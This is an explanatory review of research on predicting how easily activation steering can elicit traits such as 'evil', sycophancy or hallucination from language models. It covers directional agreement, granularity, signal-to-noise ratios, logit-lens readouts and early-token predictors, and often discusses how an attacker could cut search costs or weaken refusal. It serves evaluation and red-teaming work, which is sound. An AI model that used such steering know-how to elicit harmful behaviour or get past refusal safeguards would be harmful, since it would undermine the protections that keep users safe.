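Robertson and colleagues search with the tree-structured Parzen estimator, a method in the software library Optuna. The method first tries random settings. It then divides the finished trials into the best ones and the rest, and estimates how common each layer and each coefficient is in both groups. For the next trial it picks values that are common among the best trials and rare among the rest. If middle layers made up half of the best trials but a tenth of the others, the method would favour middle layers.

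The published results are averages over three 50-trial searches, each with a different random seed. On Gemma 3 27B, the search took about 15 trials on average to beat the best result from a fixed grid of settings.

The main measure of cost is T95. If the best score in a search is 80, T95 is the number of the first trial that scores at least 76.

### Directional agreement

The measurements use the same kind of data as the steering vector, namely 500 activation differences at each layer, one for every combination of the five instruction pairs and 100 questions. Robertson and colleagues compute these differences at the last token of the prompt, which they call the prompt boundary, and also across the answer, averaging over all its tokens. They steer with the vectors from the answers, but found that measurements at the prompt boundary better predicted which layers would work.

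Directional agreement is the average cosine similarity over all pairs of differences. With $N$ differences $d_1, \dots, d_N$ at layer $\ell$, it is

$$A_\ell = \frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<j}\frac{d_i \cdot d_j}{\|d_i\|\,\|d_j\|}$$

Each term is 1 if the two differences point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The three differences in the earlier formality example were (2, 5), (5, 4) and (2, 3). Their pairwise cosine similarities are 0.87, 0.98 and 0.95, which average to a directional agreement of 0.93. Differences between real activations have thousands of dimensions and usually agree much less.

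Braun defines directional agreement slightly differently, comparing each difference with the steering vector instead of with every other difference. If there are many differences of equal length, the average similarity to the steering vector is roughly the square root of the average similarity between pairs, so a pairwise agreement of 0.30 is about 0.55 by Braun's definition.

The idea that agreement predicts steering success is older than the work on search. Braun and colleagues grouped their 36 behaviours by how well steering worked. For the six most steerable behaviours, the individual activation differences mostly pointed along the steering vector. For the six least steerable, they were scattered, some at right angles to it. Behaviours with higher agreement had larger steering effects and fewer questions on which steering backfired. Braun and colleagues compared behaviours at one fixed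 layer, whereas Robertson and colleagues compare layers for a single trait, which makes it possible to use agreement to choose which layer to steer.

For the trait "humorous" on Gemma 3 27B, agreement rises and falls across the layers much as the trait score does. Over all 20 traits on that model, the correlation between a layer's agreement and its trait score is 0.33, so agreement accounts for about 11 per cent of the variation. The correlation is too weak to identify the best layer but may be strong enough to rule out many bad ones.

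### Granularity

Two traits with similar agreement can still differ a lot in how much search they need. Robertson and colleagues explain this by distinguishing two reasons the differences might disagree. The five instruction pairs may express the trait inconsistently, in which case better instructions could help. Or the trait may correspond to a different direction in each question. For example, joking about a tax return may change the activations differently from joking about a recipe. A single steering vector then has to be a compromise, and better instructions won't change that.

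Let $\gamma$ be the average cosine similarity over pairs of differences from the same question, and $\lambda$ the average over pairs from different questions. If $w$ is the share of pairs that come from the same question, then at each layer

$$A = w\gamma + (1-w)\lambda, \qquad G = \frac{\gamma}{A}$$

where $G$ is the granularity. The figure for a trait is the average of $G$ over all layers.

With 500 differences there are 500 × 499 / 2 = 124,750 pairs. Each question supplies five differences and therefore ten pairs, so the 100 questions supply 1,000 same-question pairs, or 0.8 per cent of the total. Overall agreement is thus almost the same number as $\lambda$. Suppose that two traits both have an agreement of 0.60 within each question:

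| Agreement within a question | Agreement across questions | Overall agreement | Granularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.302 | 1.98 |
| 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.550 | 1.09 |

For the trait in the top row, the instructions give fairly similar directions for any one question, but those directions change from question to question. The other trait has nearly the same direction throughout, so one vector should work for most questions.

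The measured values are much closer together than in this example. They run from 0.73 for "hallucinating" on Gemma 3 27B to 1.30 for "numerical", a habit of inserting numbers and dates, on Gemma 2 2B. Granularity is below 1 in 21 of the 60 combinations, which means that differences from separate questions agree more than differences from the same question. This can happen because a fifth of the cross-question pairs share an instruction pair, while same-question pairs never do. Granularity therefore falls if the wording of the instructions strongly affects the activations. A very low value may partly reflect inconsistent instructions rather than an unusually stable trait.

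Robertson and colleagues also broke down the variation in direction, measured in the answers, by source. On average, the question accounted for 42 per cent, the instruction pair for 16 per cent, and particular combinations of the two for the remaining 42 per cent. They then tried to build better vectors for eight traits on Gemma 3 27B. Giving less weight to inconsistent instructions raised the average score by 0.1 points, and dropping the most inconsistent instruction pair lowered it by 0.7. If this holds more widely, an attacker who uses a single vector can't easily overcome high granularity by preparing better examples.

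Traits whose direction depended strongly on the question in one model tended to show the same pattern in the others, with rank correlations between 0.62 and 0.87. Part of what makes a trait hard to steer may therefore be a property of the trait rather than the model. If so, searches on older models could help an evaluator forecast how hard the trait will be to steer in a new one.

### Searching only the best-agreeing layers

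To test whether agreement is useful, Robertson and colleagues ranked the layers by agreement at the prompt boundary and limited the search to the top 15. They did not restrict the choice of coefficient. Average T95 fell by about 40 per cent, from 13.7 trials to 8.2. The final best score changed by only 0.16 points on average and improved in 58 per cent of runs. On Llama, which has the most layers, T95 fell by 43 per cent and the best score rose by 0.8 points.

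The saving of 5.5 trials is small compared with the variation between searches. The published spread around the mean is 10.7 trials for the full search and 8.0 for the restricted one.

Optuna's method also draws its first ten trials at random by default, and Robertson and colleagues don't state whether they changed this setting. If they kept the default, the typical restricted search reached 95 per cent of its best score before the method began using earlier results to choose trials. The improvement would then come almost entirely from better odds on each random draw.

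Robertson and colleagues did not try 15 randomly chosen layers as a control. This matters because any restriction on the layers can lower T95 simply by leaving less to search. The closest comparison is a ranking based on activations from the answers, which they say usually failed to select the most effective layers. So at least one other way of choosing layers did worse.

Agreement also appears to do better than chance. The top 15 layers included the best layer in 75 per cent of the combinations, while 15 random layers would include it 33 per cent of the time, averaged across the three models. The chance rate is 56 per cent for Gemma 2 2B, which has 27 layers to choose from, 24 per cent for Gemma 3 27B, which has 63, and 19 per cent for Llama, which has 81.

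A harder test would compare agreement with using the same block of layers for every trait, since people who steer models already know that layers near the middle often work best. The published lists of best settings allow a rough version. For each model, a block of 15 neighbouring layers contains the best layer for most traits, and together the three blocks cover 53 of the 60 combinations of model and trait, or 88 per cent. This comparison is biased against agreement, because the blocks were chosen using the known best layers, and some of the listed settings use other ways of building the vector. Still, much of the saving may come from avoiding layers that an experienced attacker would skip anyway. To show otherwise, someone would have to choose a block using one set of traits and compare it with agreement on another.

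### When the restriction hurts

The restriction lowered the best score noticeably in 8 of the 60 combinations, by 10.8 points in the worst case. One clear example is a trait that makes Gemma 2 2B mention the Golden Gate Bridge at every opportunity. Agreement at the prompt boundary was highest in early layers, but the best settings were in layers near the end of the model, outside the top 15. The full search reached scores of 53 to 59, compared with 46 to 48 for the restricted search.

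Robertson and colleagues found a warning sign for such cases that needs no trials. They compute agreement at every layer, once at the prompt boundary and once in the answers, and correlate the two profiles. If the correlation is below 0.2, they search the top 15 layers from each ranking, usually 20 to 25 layers in total. In the 21 combinations with this warning, the wider search cut failures from eight to four. This raised the share of all combinations in which the search included the best layer from 75 to 83 per cent.

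GRACE, their full workflow, combines this check with two methods of cleaning up the steering vector. They report that it found a better setting than the standard search in 50 of the 60 combinations and never a worse one. One of the cleanup methods drops instruction pairs that disagree with the rest, and deciding whether to use it takes around a dozen extra evaluations. It raised the score for "hallucinating" by 3.2 points on Gemma 2 2B but lowered it by 1.3 points on Gemma 3 27B at the same layer and coefficient. Since cleanup made some combinations worse, GRACE's record of never doing worse than the standard search probably depends on choosing the method after seeing how it performed.

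### A separate test of choosing layers

*Sweep Less, Steer More* (Hundia, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) also supports using geometry to choose layers. It ranks them by a different statistic, the discriminability index, which measures how well the steering direction separates examples with the trait from examples without it. The experiments used three models with eight or nine billion parameters and covered five behaviours: sycophancy, hallucination, a survival instinct, a preference for short-term rewards, and corrigibility, which is roughly a willingness to accept correction. These behaviours are closer to safety concerns than most of the 20 traits above.

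A full sweep of 22 layers and five coefficients takes 110 runs per behaviour, while trying only the three top-ranked layers takes 15. On multiple-choice questions, those three layers recovered a median of 97 per cent of the full sweep's improvement. On open-ended answers, the median was 90 to 100 per cent, depending on which tokens Hundia and colleagues used to build the vector. Using only the top-ranked layer was much less reliable, with a median of 33 per cent for vectors built from the last token of the answer.

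There were exceptions even with three layers. When they steered Llama 3.1 8B towards the survival instinct, using vectors averaged over the whole answer, the score rose from 0.23 to 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1. The best layer reached 0.76. Their test sets were also small, with 50 multiple-choice questions or 32 open-ended prompts per behaviour.

Going from 110 runs to 15 is a larger reduction than going from 13.7 trials to 8.2, but much of the difference comes from the baseline. Hundia and colleagues compare their method with trying every setting, which a sensible attacker wouldn't do. The ordinary search by Robertson and colleagues reached its T95 in fewer than 15 trials on average without restricting the layers, although the models and scores were different. Hundia and colleagues also did not compare their top three layers with three random ones. Their work is good evidence that useful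 layers can be found using simple geometry in more than one set of models, but they did not try to predict how many trials a search would take.

### How well granularity predicts cost

The forecast of search length depends mainly on granularity. Traits with higher granularity tended to take more trials and to end with lower best scores. Robertson and colleagues publish two sets of coefficients for this:

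| Measure | Granularity and T95 | Granularity and best score |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation, in the abstract | 0.44 | −0.46 |
| Spearman correlation, in the body | 0.37 | −0.46 |

Pearson correlation measures how closely the points follow a straight line. Spearman correlation uses only their rank order, so a few extreme searches affect it less. The two figures for T95 can therefore differ.

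The body of the paper attributes the Spearman correlation for best score to Gemma 3 27B and the one for T95 to Llama, but an appendix describes both as pooled over the three models. The appendix is right, because a correlation of 0.37 has a p-value of about 0.003, the published value, with the 60 pooled points, but about 0.11 with the 20 points from a single model. The appendix also says that the correlations within single models were "mostly" statistically significant, which implies that at least one was not.

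Granularity and best score are negatively correlated within each model. The published values for each trait give Spearman correlations of about −0.38 for Gemma 3 27B, −0.45 for Llama and −0.51 for Gemma 2 2B. The pooled correlation therefore does not seem to come mainly from differences between models, although Gemma 3 27B has lower granularity and higher scores than the others, which would make the pooled points slope downwards even if granularity had no effect within a model. An evaluator comparing several behaviours in one model could get some guidance from granularity, but the correlations are very uncertain with only 20 traits per model.

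These correlations are too weak for a precise forecast. A Pearson correlation of 0.44 means that granularity accounts for about 19 per cent of the variation in T95. Granularity may still help an evaluator decide which of two behaviours is likely to take longer. Robertson and colleagues describe the relationship as a consistent trend, not a deterministic law. They publish no test in which they predict the number of trials for a new trait and compare the prediction with the result.

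Only one of the 20 traits was plainly harmful. The study defines "evil" as actively seeking to harm, manipulate or cause suffering to people. The trait's best scores were 79.8 on Gemma 3 27B, 59.9 on Llama and 55.3 on Gemma 2 2B, the lowest of any trait on the last two models. Its granularity was among the five highest on those two models, as expected for a trait that is hard to steer. "Sycophantic" and "hallucinating" also matter for safety, but none of the traits is compliance with dangerous requests. With so few harmful examples, the data can't show whether granularity predicts how hard it is to elicit harmful behaviour in general.

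### The price of the measurements

Measuring pre-search features uses no trials, but it does require generating text. Five instruction pairs, with two sides to each pair and 100 questions, produce 1,000 answers per trait. One trial produces 100 answers, so preparing the activations takes about as much text generation as ten trials. Restricting the layers saves 5.5 trials on average. If we count all the text generated for the activations toward the forecast, the measurements require more generation than they save in a single search.

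On Gemma 3 27B, generating 1,000 answers takes about 40 minutes on one Nvidia H100 processor, while running and grading 5.5 trials takes about 25 minutes. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that the price in an index of actual rentals was $2.74 an hour in mid-October, while the median advertised price was $3.53. At $2.74 an hour, generating the answers costs about $1.80, and skipping the 5.5 trials saves about $1.10.

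An attacker who has already decided to steer needs the 1,000 answers anyway, so saving 25 minutes benefits them, but only if they stop once they find a good enough setting. An attacker who always runs 50 trials saves no time, though they may find a slightly better setting.

An evaluator who wants a forecast and doesn't intend to steer can measure agreement and granularity at the prompt boundary by having the model read the 1,000 prompts without answering them, which takes much less compute. Checking for the warning sign described above does require the answers, because the check compares activations at the prompt boundary with activations from the answers.

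Even so, running the search itself costs about ten dollars on Gemma 3 27B at the same rental price, so an evaluator with a few behaviours to check would do better to run it and get a direct result. Forecasting would be more useful if there were hundreds of behaviours and model versions to cover, or if each trial were expensive because human experts had to grade the answers. It would also be more useful for attacks that take thousands of trials, but nobody knows whether correlations from short searches over one layer and one coefficient would hold for those attacks.

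### Why T95 can mislead about attackers

T95 always has a value, and it also depends less than a fixed threshold on how strict the grader is, which helps when comparing search methods. When Robertson and colleagues had three AI models grade the same answers from Gemma 3 27B, the average trait scores were 59.2, 47.7 and 40.1. The graders largely agreed about which settings were better, so they should give similar values of T95, but a fixed threshold of 50 might be easy to reach with one grader and hard with another.

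An attacker, though, wants the model to show enough of a behaviour to be useful, and 95 per cent of the best score may be nowhere near enough. Consider two behaviours that evaluators grade from 0 to 100 for the behaviour alone, leaving out coherence:

| | Behaviour A | Behaviour B |
|---|---|---|
| Best score in 50 trials | 40 | 90 |
| Score needed for T95 | 38 | 85.5 |
| T95 | 3 trials | 20 trials |
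| Trials to reach a score of 60 | not reached in 50 | 8 |

Behaviour A peaks on the third trial, so T95 makes it look nearly seven times easier to elicit than B. But an attacker who needs a score of 60 can reach it with B in eight trials and may never reach it with A. A developer who used T95 to decide which behaviour needed stronger safeguards would wrongly choose A.

The scoring formula makes this problem worse in the experiments, because coherence alone can earn a score of 50. The best score for "evil" on Gemma 2 2B was 55.3, so a trial needed about 52.5 to count towards T95. A perfectly coherent answer graded 5 out of 100 for evil would reach that. The model might therefore meet the T95 threshold while behaving almost normally. Since traits with high granularity also tend to have low best scores, some of the hardest traits may have misleadingly short searches, which would distort the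 correlation between granularity and T95.

T95 also depends on how long the search runs. Suppose the best score after 50 trials is 80, and the first score above 76 came at trial 6. If the attacker continues and first beats 80 at trial 150, with a score of 90, T95 jumps from 6 to 150. An attacker who needed a score of 70 would have reached it by trial 6 in either case.

The correlation with best score may therefore be more useful to an evaluator than the correlation with T95, since it bears on whether a search can reach a dangerous level at all. A better forecast would predict both the chance of reaching a fixed threshold and the number of trials it takes. This could be tested without new experiments, because VITA-Group's *GRACE*, the code release for the study, includes the trial histories. Anyone could set a threshold, find the first trial that reached it in each search, and count the searches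 that never did. Separate grades for trait and coherence would be better still, because a threshold on the trait alone would exclude answers whose scores come mostly from coherence.

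## Other cheap measurements that predict what can be steered

Robertson and colleagues compared granularity directly with the number of trials in a search. Other researchers have found much higher correlations with measurements that take little compute, but those measurements mostly predict something else, such as how strongly a model responds to a steering vector or which layer responds best.

A behaviour that responds strongly to steering should take fewer trials to elicit, because more settings will reach a given threshold. Someone who tries settings at random needs five trials on average if one setting in five works, and fifty if one in fifty does. But two behaviours can have the same maximum response even if one can be elicited over a wide range of coefficients and the other only over a very narrow one. A measurement's high correlation with strength of effect is therefore only indirect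 evidence that it predicts how many trials a search will take.

The measurements also differ in how much compute they need. The least demanding uses only the stored weights, several require running the model on some text, and the most demanding requires generating the start of a steered answer.

### Crowded directions in the weights

A sparse autoencoder is a separate, smaller network that researchers train to break a model's activations into recognisable parts. It contains a large dictionary of directions, called features, and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them. A feature's direction can serve as a ready-made steering vector, but choosing the right feature is hard because the text that activates it doesn't fully describe its effect on the output (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025, *SAEs Are Good for Steering*).

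Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, tried to predict from the dictionary alone how large a coefficient each feature needs. They worked with features related to refusal, and defined difficulty as the smallest coefficient that raises a model's refusal rate by ten percentage points:

$$\alpha^*(f) = \min\{\alpha : B(\alpha, f) - B(0) \geq 0.10\}$$

$B(\alpha, f)$ is the refusal rate on 100 prompts with feature $f$ added at coefficient $\alpha$. The experiments used eight positive coefficients between 0.25 and 20. The main predictor is neighbour density, the average cosine similarity between a feature's direction and those of its 50 nearest neighbours in the dictionary.

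Density could matter because steering along one direction also moves the activation along similar ones. If two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.3, adding 10 units along one adds about 3 units along the other. In a crowded part of the dictionary, many neighbours each get a small push, and if they also promote refusal, the effects add up. Consistent with this, Khan and colleagues found that the neighbours of easy features were about 3.4 times as closely aligned with refusal as the neighbours of hard ones. (They defined the refusal direction as the average of the features they had selected, so a feature surrounded by other selected features would do well on this test almost automatically.)

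Features in denser neighbourhoods tended to need smaller coefficients. The strongest correlation was −0.546, for 73 features at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. On Gemma 2 2B, the correlation was −0.288 at layer 20 and −0.512 at layer 22, but only −0.125 at layer 24, near the output, where steering often made the text incoherent. On Llama 3.1 8B, it was about −0.2 at both layers tested.

Khan and colleagues also tested how well the measurements separate easy features, with a minimum coefficient of 3 or less, from harder ones. They report the AUROC, the probability that a predictor ranks a random easy feature as easier than a random hard one. Guessing gives 0.5, and their results ranged from 0.610 to 0.822. Their attempts to predict the coefficient itself failed, explaining at most 7 per cent of its variation.

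The coefficient needed to reach the threshold varied little between features. At layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, 87 of the 88 features that reached it did so at a coefficient of 2, 3 or 5. Someone who tried the eight coefficients in ascending order would get to 2 on the fourth trial and to 5 on the sixth, so even a perfect forecast would save only three to five trials for each of these features. An attacker with a hundred candidate features also needs only one that works.

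The pattern partly reversed on Qwen3 8B. Fifteen of the 113 features never reached the threshold, and these tended to be in denser neighbourhoods. Among the other 98, density was unrelated to difficulty. An evaluator who had learned from Gemma that features in dense neighbourhoods are easy to steer would have been wrong about which Qwen features are hardest to steer.

This forecast is also not quite weights-only. It requires a trained autoencoder, though public ones exist for many open-weight models. Khan and colleagues also chose which features to rank by running the model on prompts and then checking whether amplifying each candidate changed the output, which is already a crude intervention. Density still added some predictive information. In one set of 89 features, its correlation with the minimum coefficient was −0.435, compared with −0.339 for the change in refusals during an actual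 steered run at a coefficient of 1.

All of these experiments strengthened refusal, whereas an attacker would want to weaken it. Khan and colleagues leave weakening refusal to future work, and a feature that easily adds refusals may not easily remove them.

Similar statistics may help to predict side effects. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, used them on four models to forecast how consistent a feature's effect is and how much it disturbs unrelated features. Side effects could lengthen a search by leaving fewer coefficients at which the text is usable, but predicting them is different from predicting the number of trials.

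### Signal and noise in the activations

For a little more computing, an evaluator can run the unmodified model on contrasting examples and record its activations. Bhattarai and Alhanai summarise these activations with a signal-to-noise ratio:

$$\mathrm{SNR} = \frac{\|\mu\|^2}{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma^{+}) + \mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma^{-})}$$

Here $\mu$ is the steering vector, and $\Sigma^{+}$ and $\Sigma^{-}$ are the covariance matrices of the examples with and without the trait. The trace, $\mathrm{Tr}$, of each matrix is the sum of the variances of the activation's components. The ratio is high when the averages of the two sets are far apart compared with the scatter around them.

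In the earlier formality example, the steering vector (3, 4) has a squared length of 25. The formal and casual answers each have a variance of 1 in both of their numbers. These four variances add up to a noise of 4, so the ratio is 25/4 = 6.25.

Bhattarai and Alhanai tested the ratio on six models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They used 38 multiple-choice datasets: 26 on personality and attitudes, five on truthfulness and seven on safety. They used half of each dataset to build the steering vector and compute the ratio. On the other half, they applied the vector with a range of coefficients and fitted a straight line to the model's average preference for the target answer. They measured steerability by the slope of that line, so the ratio was meant to predict the change in preference per unit of coefficient.

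The correlation between the ratio and the slope was 0.76 across all models, datasets and layers, and ranged from 0.69 to 0.82 in individual models. After removing average differences between datasets, which leaves mainly comparisons between layers, the correlation was 0.74, or 0.56 using ranks. After removing differences between layers, which leaves mainly comparisons between behaviours, it was also 0.74, or 0.72 using ranks. The ratio seems to be a good guide to which behaviours respond strongly and a somewhat weaker guide to which layer to use.

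Part of the correlation may come from the length of the vectors. Bhattarai and Alhanai don't rescale them, so a longer vector shifts the activations further at the same coefficient, and squared length is also the numerator of the ratio. On the personality datasets, squared length alone correlated with the slope at 0.60 to 0.72 in the Qwen and Gemma models. An attacker who searches over coefficients can compensate for a short vector with a larger coefficient, so this part of the correlation has little to do with how much searching the attack takes.

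Length can't be the whole explanation, though. In the two Llama models, the correlation between length and the slope was −0.03 and 0.12, while the full ratio reached 0.70 and 0.65. Directional agreement, which doesn't depend on the length of the steering vector, did nearly as well as the ratio, with correlations between 0.63 and 0.82 over all the datasets. More complex measures of the shape of the activations did no better than the ratio or directional agreement.

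### Why the ratio might work

To find out what the ratio measures, Bhattarai and Alhanai built artificial activations from known directions, one for the trait and the others for unrelated features that acted as noise. They built a steering vector from 400 pairs of examples in the usual way, then measured how closely it aligned with the trait direction. Across 6,000 runs, the ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with this alignment. It was only weakly correlated with the number of unrelated features active at once (−0.33) and was unrelated to how much the directions overlapped.

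This suggests that steering works when the examples allow the average difference to recover the right direction. If so, a low ratio could mean that the examples are poor, and an attacker with better examples might succeed where the forecast predicted failure. (Robertson and colleagues had little success, though, when they tried to improve vectors by cleaning up inconsistent instructions.)

The correlation of 0.91 makes the artificial test look more informative than it is. The researchers varied the gap between the two sets of examples along the true direction, and a larger gap both raises the ratio and makes the direction easier to recover. The test also assumes that the trait is a single direction, which is often in doubt for a real behaviour.

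### The seven safety datasets

Bhattarai and Alhanai report separate results for safety, and the correlations are slightly higher than for all the datasets together:

| Model | All 38 datasets | Seven safety datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.75 | 0.83 |

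These numbers are encouraging, but the datasets mostly test whether a model can recognise safe conduct. They cover offensiveness, bias, physical health, mental health, illegal activities, ethics, and privacy and property. Each question has a safe answer, which counts as correct, and one or more unsafe ones. The steering vector points towards the safe answer, and making a model more likely to choose that answer is quite different from making it stop refusing dangerous requests.

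The sample is also smaller than it appears. Each combination of dataset and layer counts as one observation, so seven datasets produce hundreds of points. But neighbouring layers of a model have similar activations and respond similarly to steering. If the ratio and the slope both rise towards the middle layers in every dataset, the correlation will be high even if the ratio doesn't distinguish one safety behaviour from another.

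### Separation along the steering direction

The signal-to-noise ratio counts scatter in every direction, including directions that steering doesn't touch. Braun and colleagues measured only the scatter along the steering vector, using the discriminability index:

$$d' = \frac{|m_{+} - m_{-}|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}(s_{+}^2 + s_{-}^2)}}$$

Here $m_{+}$ and $m_{-}$ are the average positions of the two sets of examples along the steering direction, and $s_{+}^2$ and $s_{-}^2$ are their variances. In the formality example, the formal answers lie at 4.8, 3.8 and 3.4 and the casual ones at −0.4, −2.4 and −0.2, so the two sets don't overlap. The averages are 4 and −1 and the variances are 0.52 and 1.48, so $d' = 5/\sqrt{1} = 5$.

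Across the 36 behaviours that Braun and colleagues steered in Llama 2 7B, a higher index was associated with a larger average effect and with fewer questions on which steering backfired. The second result may be more useful for forecasting, since a setting that backfires on many questions is unlikely to reach a high average score. But they steered at one fixed layer and mostly with one coefficient, rather than searching for a setting, so they could not test whether the index predicts how long a search would take.

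The direction along which the evaluator measures separation matters. Braun also trained classifiers to find the direction that best separates the two sets of activations. For behaviours that were hard to steer, the sets overlapped along the steering vector but separated almost completely along the classifiers' directions. This is expected, because each behaviour had 1,000 activations of 4,096 numbers each, and a classifier can usually separate any two sets of that size. Braun concludes that separation predicts reliability whichever direction is used. However, the index for one of the two classifiers had no significant correlation with the index along the steering vector, so it seems safer to measure along the vector that will be used for steering.

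Braun also found that directional agreement can mislead. The experiments compared seven formats for the examples, some with the answer filled in and others with added instructions or worked examples. Adding instructions or worked examples made the activation differences agree more closely. With some of these formats, a vector built from only ten pairs was almost identical to one built from 500. Yet no format gave consistently better steering than the others. Rewriting the examples could therefore make a behaviour look easier to steer, so evaluators should compare agreement between behaviours only when the format is the same.

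The measurements need little data. For most behaviours, 150 pairs in the standard format were enough to produce a vector with a cosine similarity above 0.95 to the one from 500 pairs. The model only has to read the 300 short texts in those pairs, without generating any text.

### Reading the middle layers through the output matrix

To choose the next token, a model multiplies its final vector by an output matrix, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. Researchers can apply the same matrix to vectors from earlier layers, since all layers write to the same residual stream. This technique, called the logit lens, roughly shows which token the model would choose if it stopped at that layer.

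Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, uses it to forecast steering. The test prompts each have a single correct next token, as in "Paris is the capital of", and the measure at layer $\ell$ is the share of prompts for which that token already has the highest score:

$$A(\ell) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\arg\max_{v}\,\big(W\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell^{(i)})\big)_v = t_i\right]$$

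Here $W$ is the output matrix, $\mathrm{norm}$ is the rescaling the model applies before using it, $h_\ell^{(i)}$ is the activation for prompt $i$, and $t_i$ is the correct token. Adding a steering vector $d$ to the activation changes the token scores by roughly $Wd$. If that change doesn't favour the target token, the steering probably won't either. A high readout means that the model already represents the concept in a form its output matrix can use.

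Billa tested this on 24 families of simple concepts, such as Europe versus Asia or solid versus liquid, all with two possible answers and similar prompts. Billa measured the effect of steering as the largest increase in the target token's probability at any layer. On Gemma 2 2B, the continent family had a peak readout of 0.41, and steering raised the target's probability by up to 0.20. The ancient versus modern family had a readout of zero, and steering had no effect on it. Across the families, the rank correlation between peak readout and steering effect was 0.86 to 0.91 in five models.

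The correlation depends heavily on how similar the families are. When Billa compared families with different kinds of prompts and different numbers of possible answers, the correlation fell to 0.18 and was not statistically significant. An evaluator's list of harmful behaviours would resemble these mixed families much more than the matched ones.

Some of the high correlation also comes from easy cases. Many families have a readout of almost zero and barely respond to steering, so any sensible measure would rank them lowest. Among families with a readout above 0.1, the correlation was only about 0.5 on Pythia 2.8B and Gemma 2 2B, though it was still 0.84 to 0.93 on the other three models. These subsets contain 9 to 14 families each.

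### A shortcut for choosing layers

Billa also uses the readout to choose a layer. In five broader families on Gemma 2 2B, the layer with the highest readout, excluding the final layer, gave at least 99 per cent of the best possible effect. Reading every layer takes one ordinary pass per prompt, about a thirtieth of the compute needed to steer each layer of a 32-layer model in turn.

However, always steering at the second-to-last layer does almost as well. It gave at least 99 per cent of the best effect in three of the five families, 92 per cent in another and 79 per cent in the last. The readout clearly beats the common practice of steering in the middle of the model, which had almost no effect on these factual concepts, but anyone who knows that such concepts respond near the end can get most of that advantage without it.

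A trained classifier was a much worse predictor of whether steering would work. It could tell the answers apart more than 93 per cent of the time at every layer, including early ones where steering did nothing. As with Braun's classifiers, the activations can contain information in a form that a steering vector can't use. Billa suggests that methods other than an average difference might still steer such concepts, so a low readout shouldn't reassure a developer that a behaviour can't be elicited.

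The measure's biggest limitation for harmful behaviour is that it requires one correct token. A model can deceive a user or comply with a dangerous request in thousands of ways, and no single token marks success. Billa proposes ways to extend the measure to longer answers but leaves systematic tests to later work.

### Predicting one model's response from another

A developer might use even less compute by measuring a small model and applying the result to a large one. Billa's results offer some support for this. The readout on Qwen 1.5B, which runs on an ordinary laptop, had a rank correlation of 0.85 with steering strength on Llama 8B and 0.88 with steering strength on Qwen 7B. Measurements on Gemma 2 2B predicted steering strength on the same two larger models about as well.

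This fits Robertson and colleagues' finding that traits with high granularity in one model tend to have it in others. But Billa's concepts are things like continents and states of matter, which any competent model learns from similar text. Refusal and honesty depend much more on how each developer trains its model after pretraining, so there is less reason to expect them to carry over between models.

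### The first few steered tokens

The predictor that takes the most compute also comes closest to forecasting a search. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) introduces ASTEER, a dataset of about 1.4 million steered answers. It covers 150 concepts, 50 ordinary prompts, three small models and two ways of building the steering vector, with 45 strengths for one and 18 for the other. The concepts range from using emojis to adopting the persona of a caring peer. A language model labelled each answer understeered if the concept was missing, oversteered if the answer no longer made sense, and successful if it was coherent and showed the concept.

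Only 11 to 23 per cent of the steered answers succeeded, depending on the model and method. As the steering strength increased, the success rate usually rose, then fell as the text became incoherent. For some concepts, the vector went from having no effect to producing nonsense within a small range of strengths, while for others a wide range worked. The width of this range directly affects how much searching it takes to find a strength that works, and a measure of the strongest effect can miss it.

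Fan and colleagues then trained a predictor, SteerBoost, to guess the label from the start of the answer:

1. Steer the model at a chosen strength and let it write the first six tokens.
2. Run the unsteered model on the same text, so that any difference in activations must come from steering.
3. Compare the two sets of activations at several tokens and layers, for example by measuring how closely the change still follows the steering vector.
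4. Feed these comparisons to a set of decision trees, which estimate the probability of each label.

The predictor's score is macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores for the three labels. For each label, F1 combines the share of predictions that are right with the share of actual cases that the predictor finds. For vectors built from average differences, macro-F1 was around 0.80 on familiar concepts and 0.72 on 30 concepts left out of training. For the other method, it was between 0.65 and 0.69 on new concepts. SteerBoost found 87 to 93 per cent of the oversteered answers but mistook 20 to 37 per cent of the successful ones for understeered, which would make a model look harder to steer than it is.

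This is a probing feature rather than a pre-search one, because it requires a finished steering vector, a layer and a specific strength, and the model has to start answering under their influence. Each prediction in effect runs the first few words of a trial, which takes far less compute than a full trial. Testing all 45 strengths on one prompt takes 45 × 6 = 270 steered tokens, about the length of one full answer in the searches by Robertson and colleagues.

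Fan and colleagues used the predictions to decide which strengths to try first. With up to 20 full attempts per prompt, their search succeeded about 98 per cent as often as trying every strength and generated about 11 per cent as many tokens. It needed about 40 per cent as many tokens as a more sensible baseline, which starts with weak steering and stops at the first success. They count a search as successful if any strength works on a single prompt, which is closer to what an attacker wants than a good average over 100 questions.

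An evaluator could also use the predictions to forecast how many trials a search will take. Suppose the three most promising strengths have predicted chances of success of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. If the outcomes were independent, the chance that all three fail would be 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.21, so the search would have a 79 per cent chance of succeeding within three trials. But the outcomes are related, because the trials use the same prompt and vector, and if steering fails at one strength, it may also fail at the next. ASTEER includes the result at every strength, so researchers could use it to check and correct such forecasts.

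### What each measurement predicts

The results below are not directly comparable, since each study used different behaviours and a different definition of success.

| Measurement | What it requires | What it predicts | Main result | Evidence about search cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour density (Khan and colleagues) | Weights of a trained sparse autoencoder and a list of candidate features | Smallest coefficient that works | Correlation up to −0.546; AUROC 0.610 to 0.822 | None on the number of trials |
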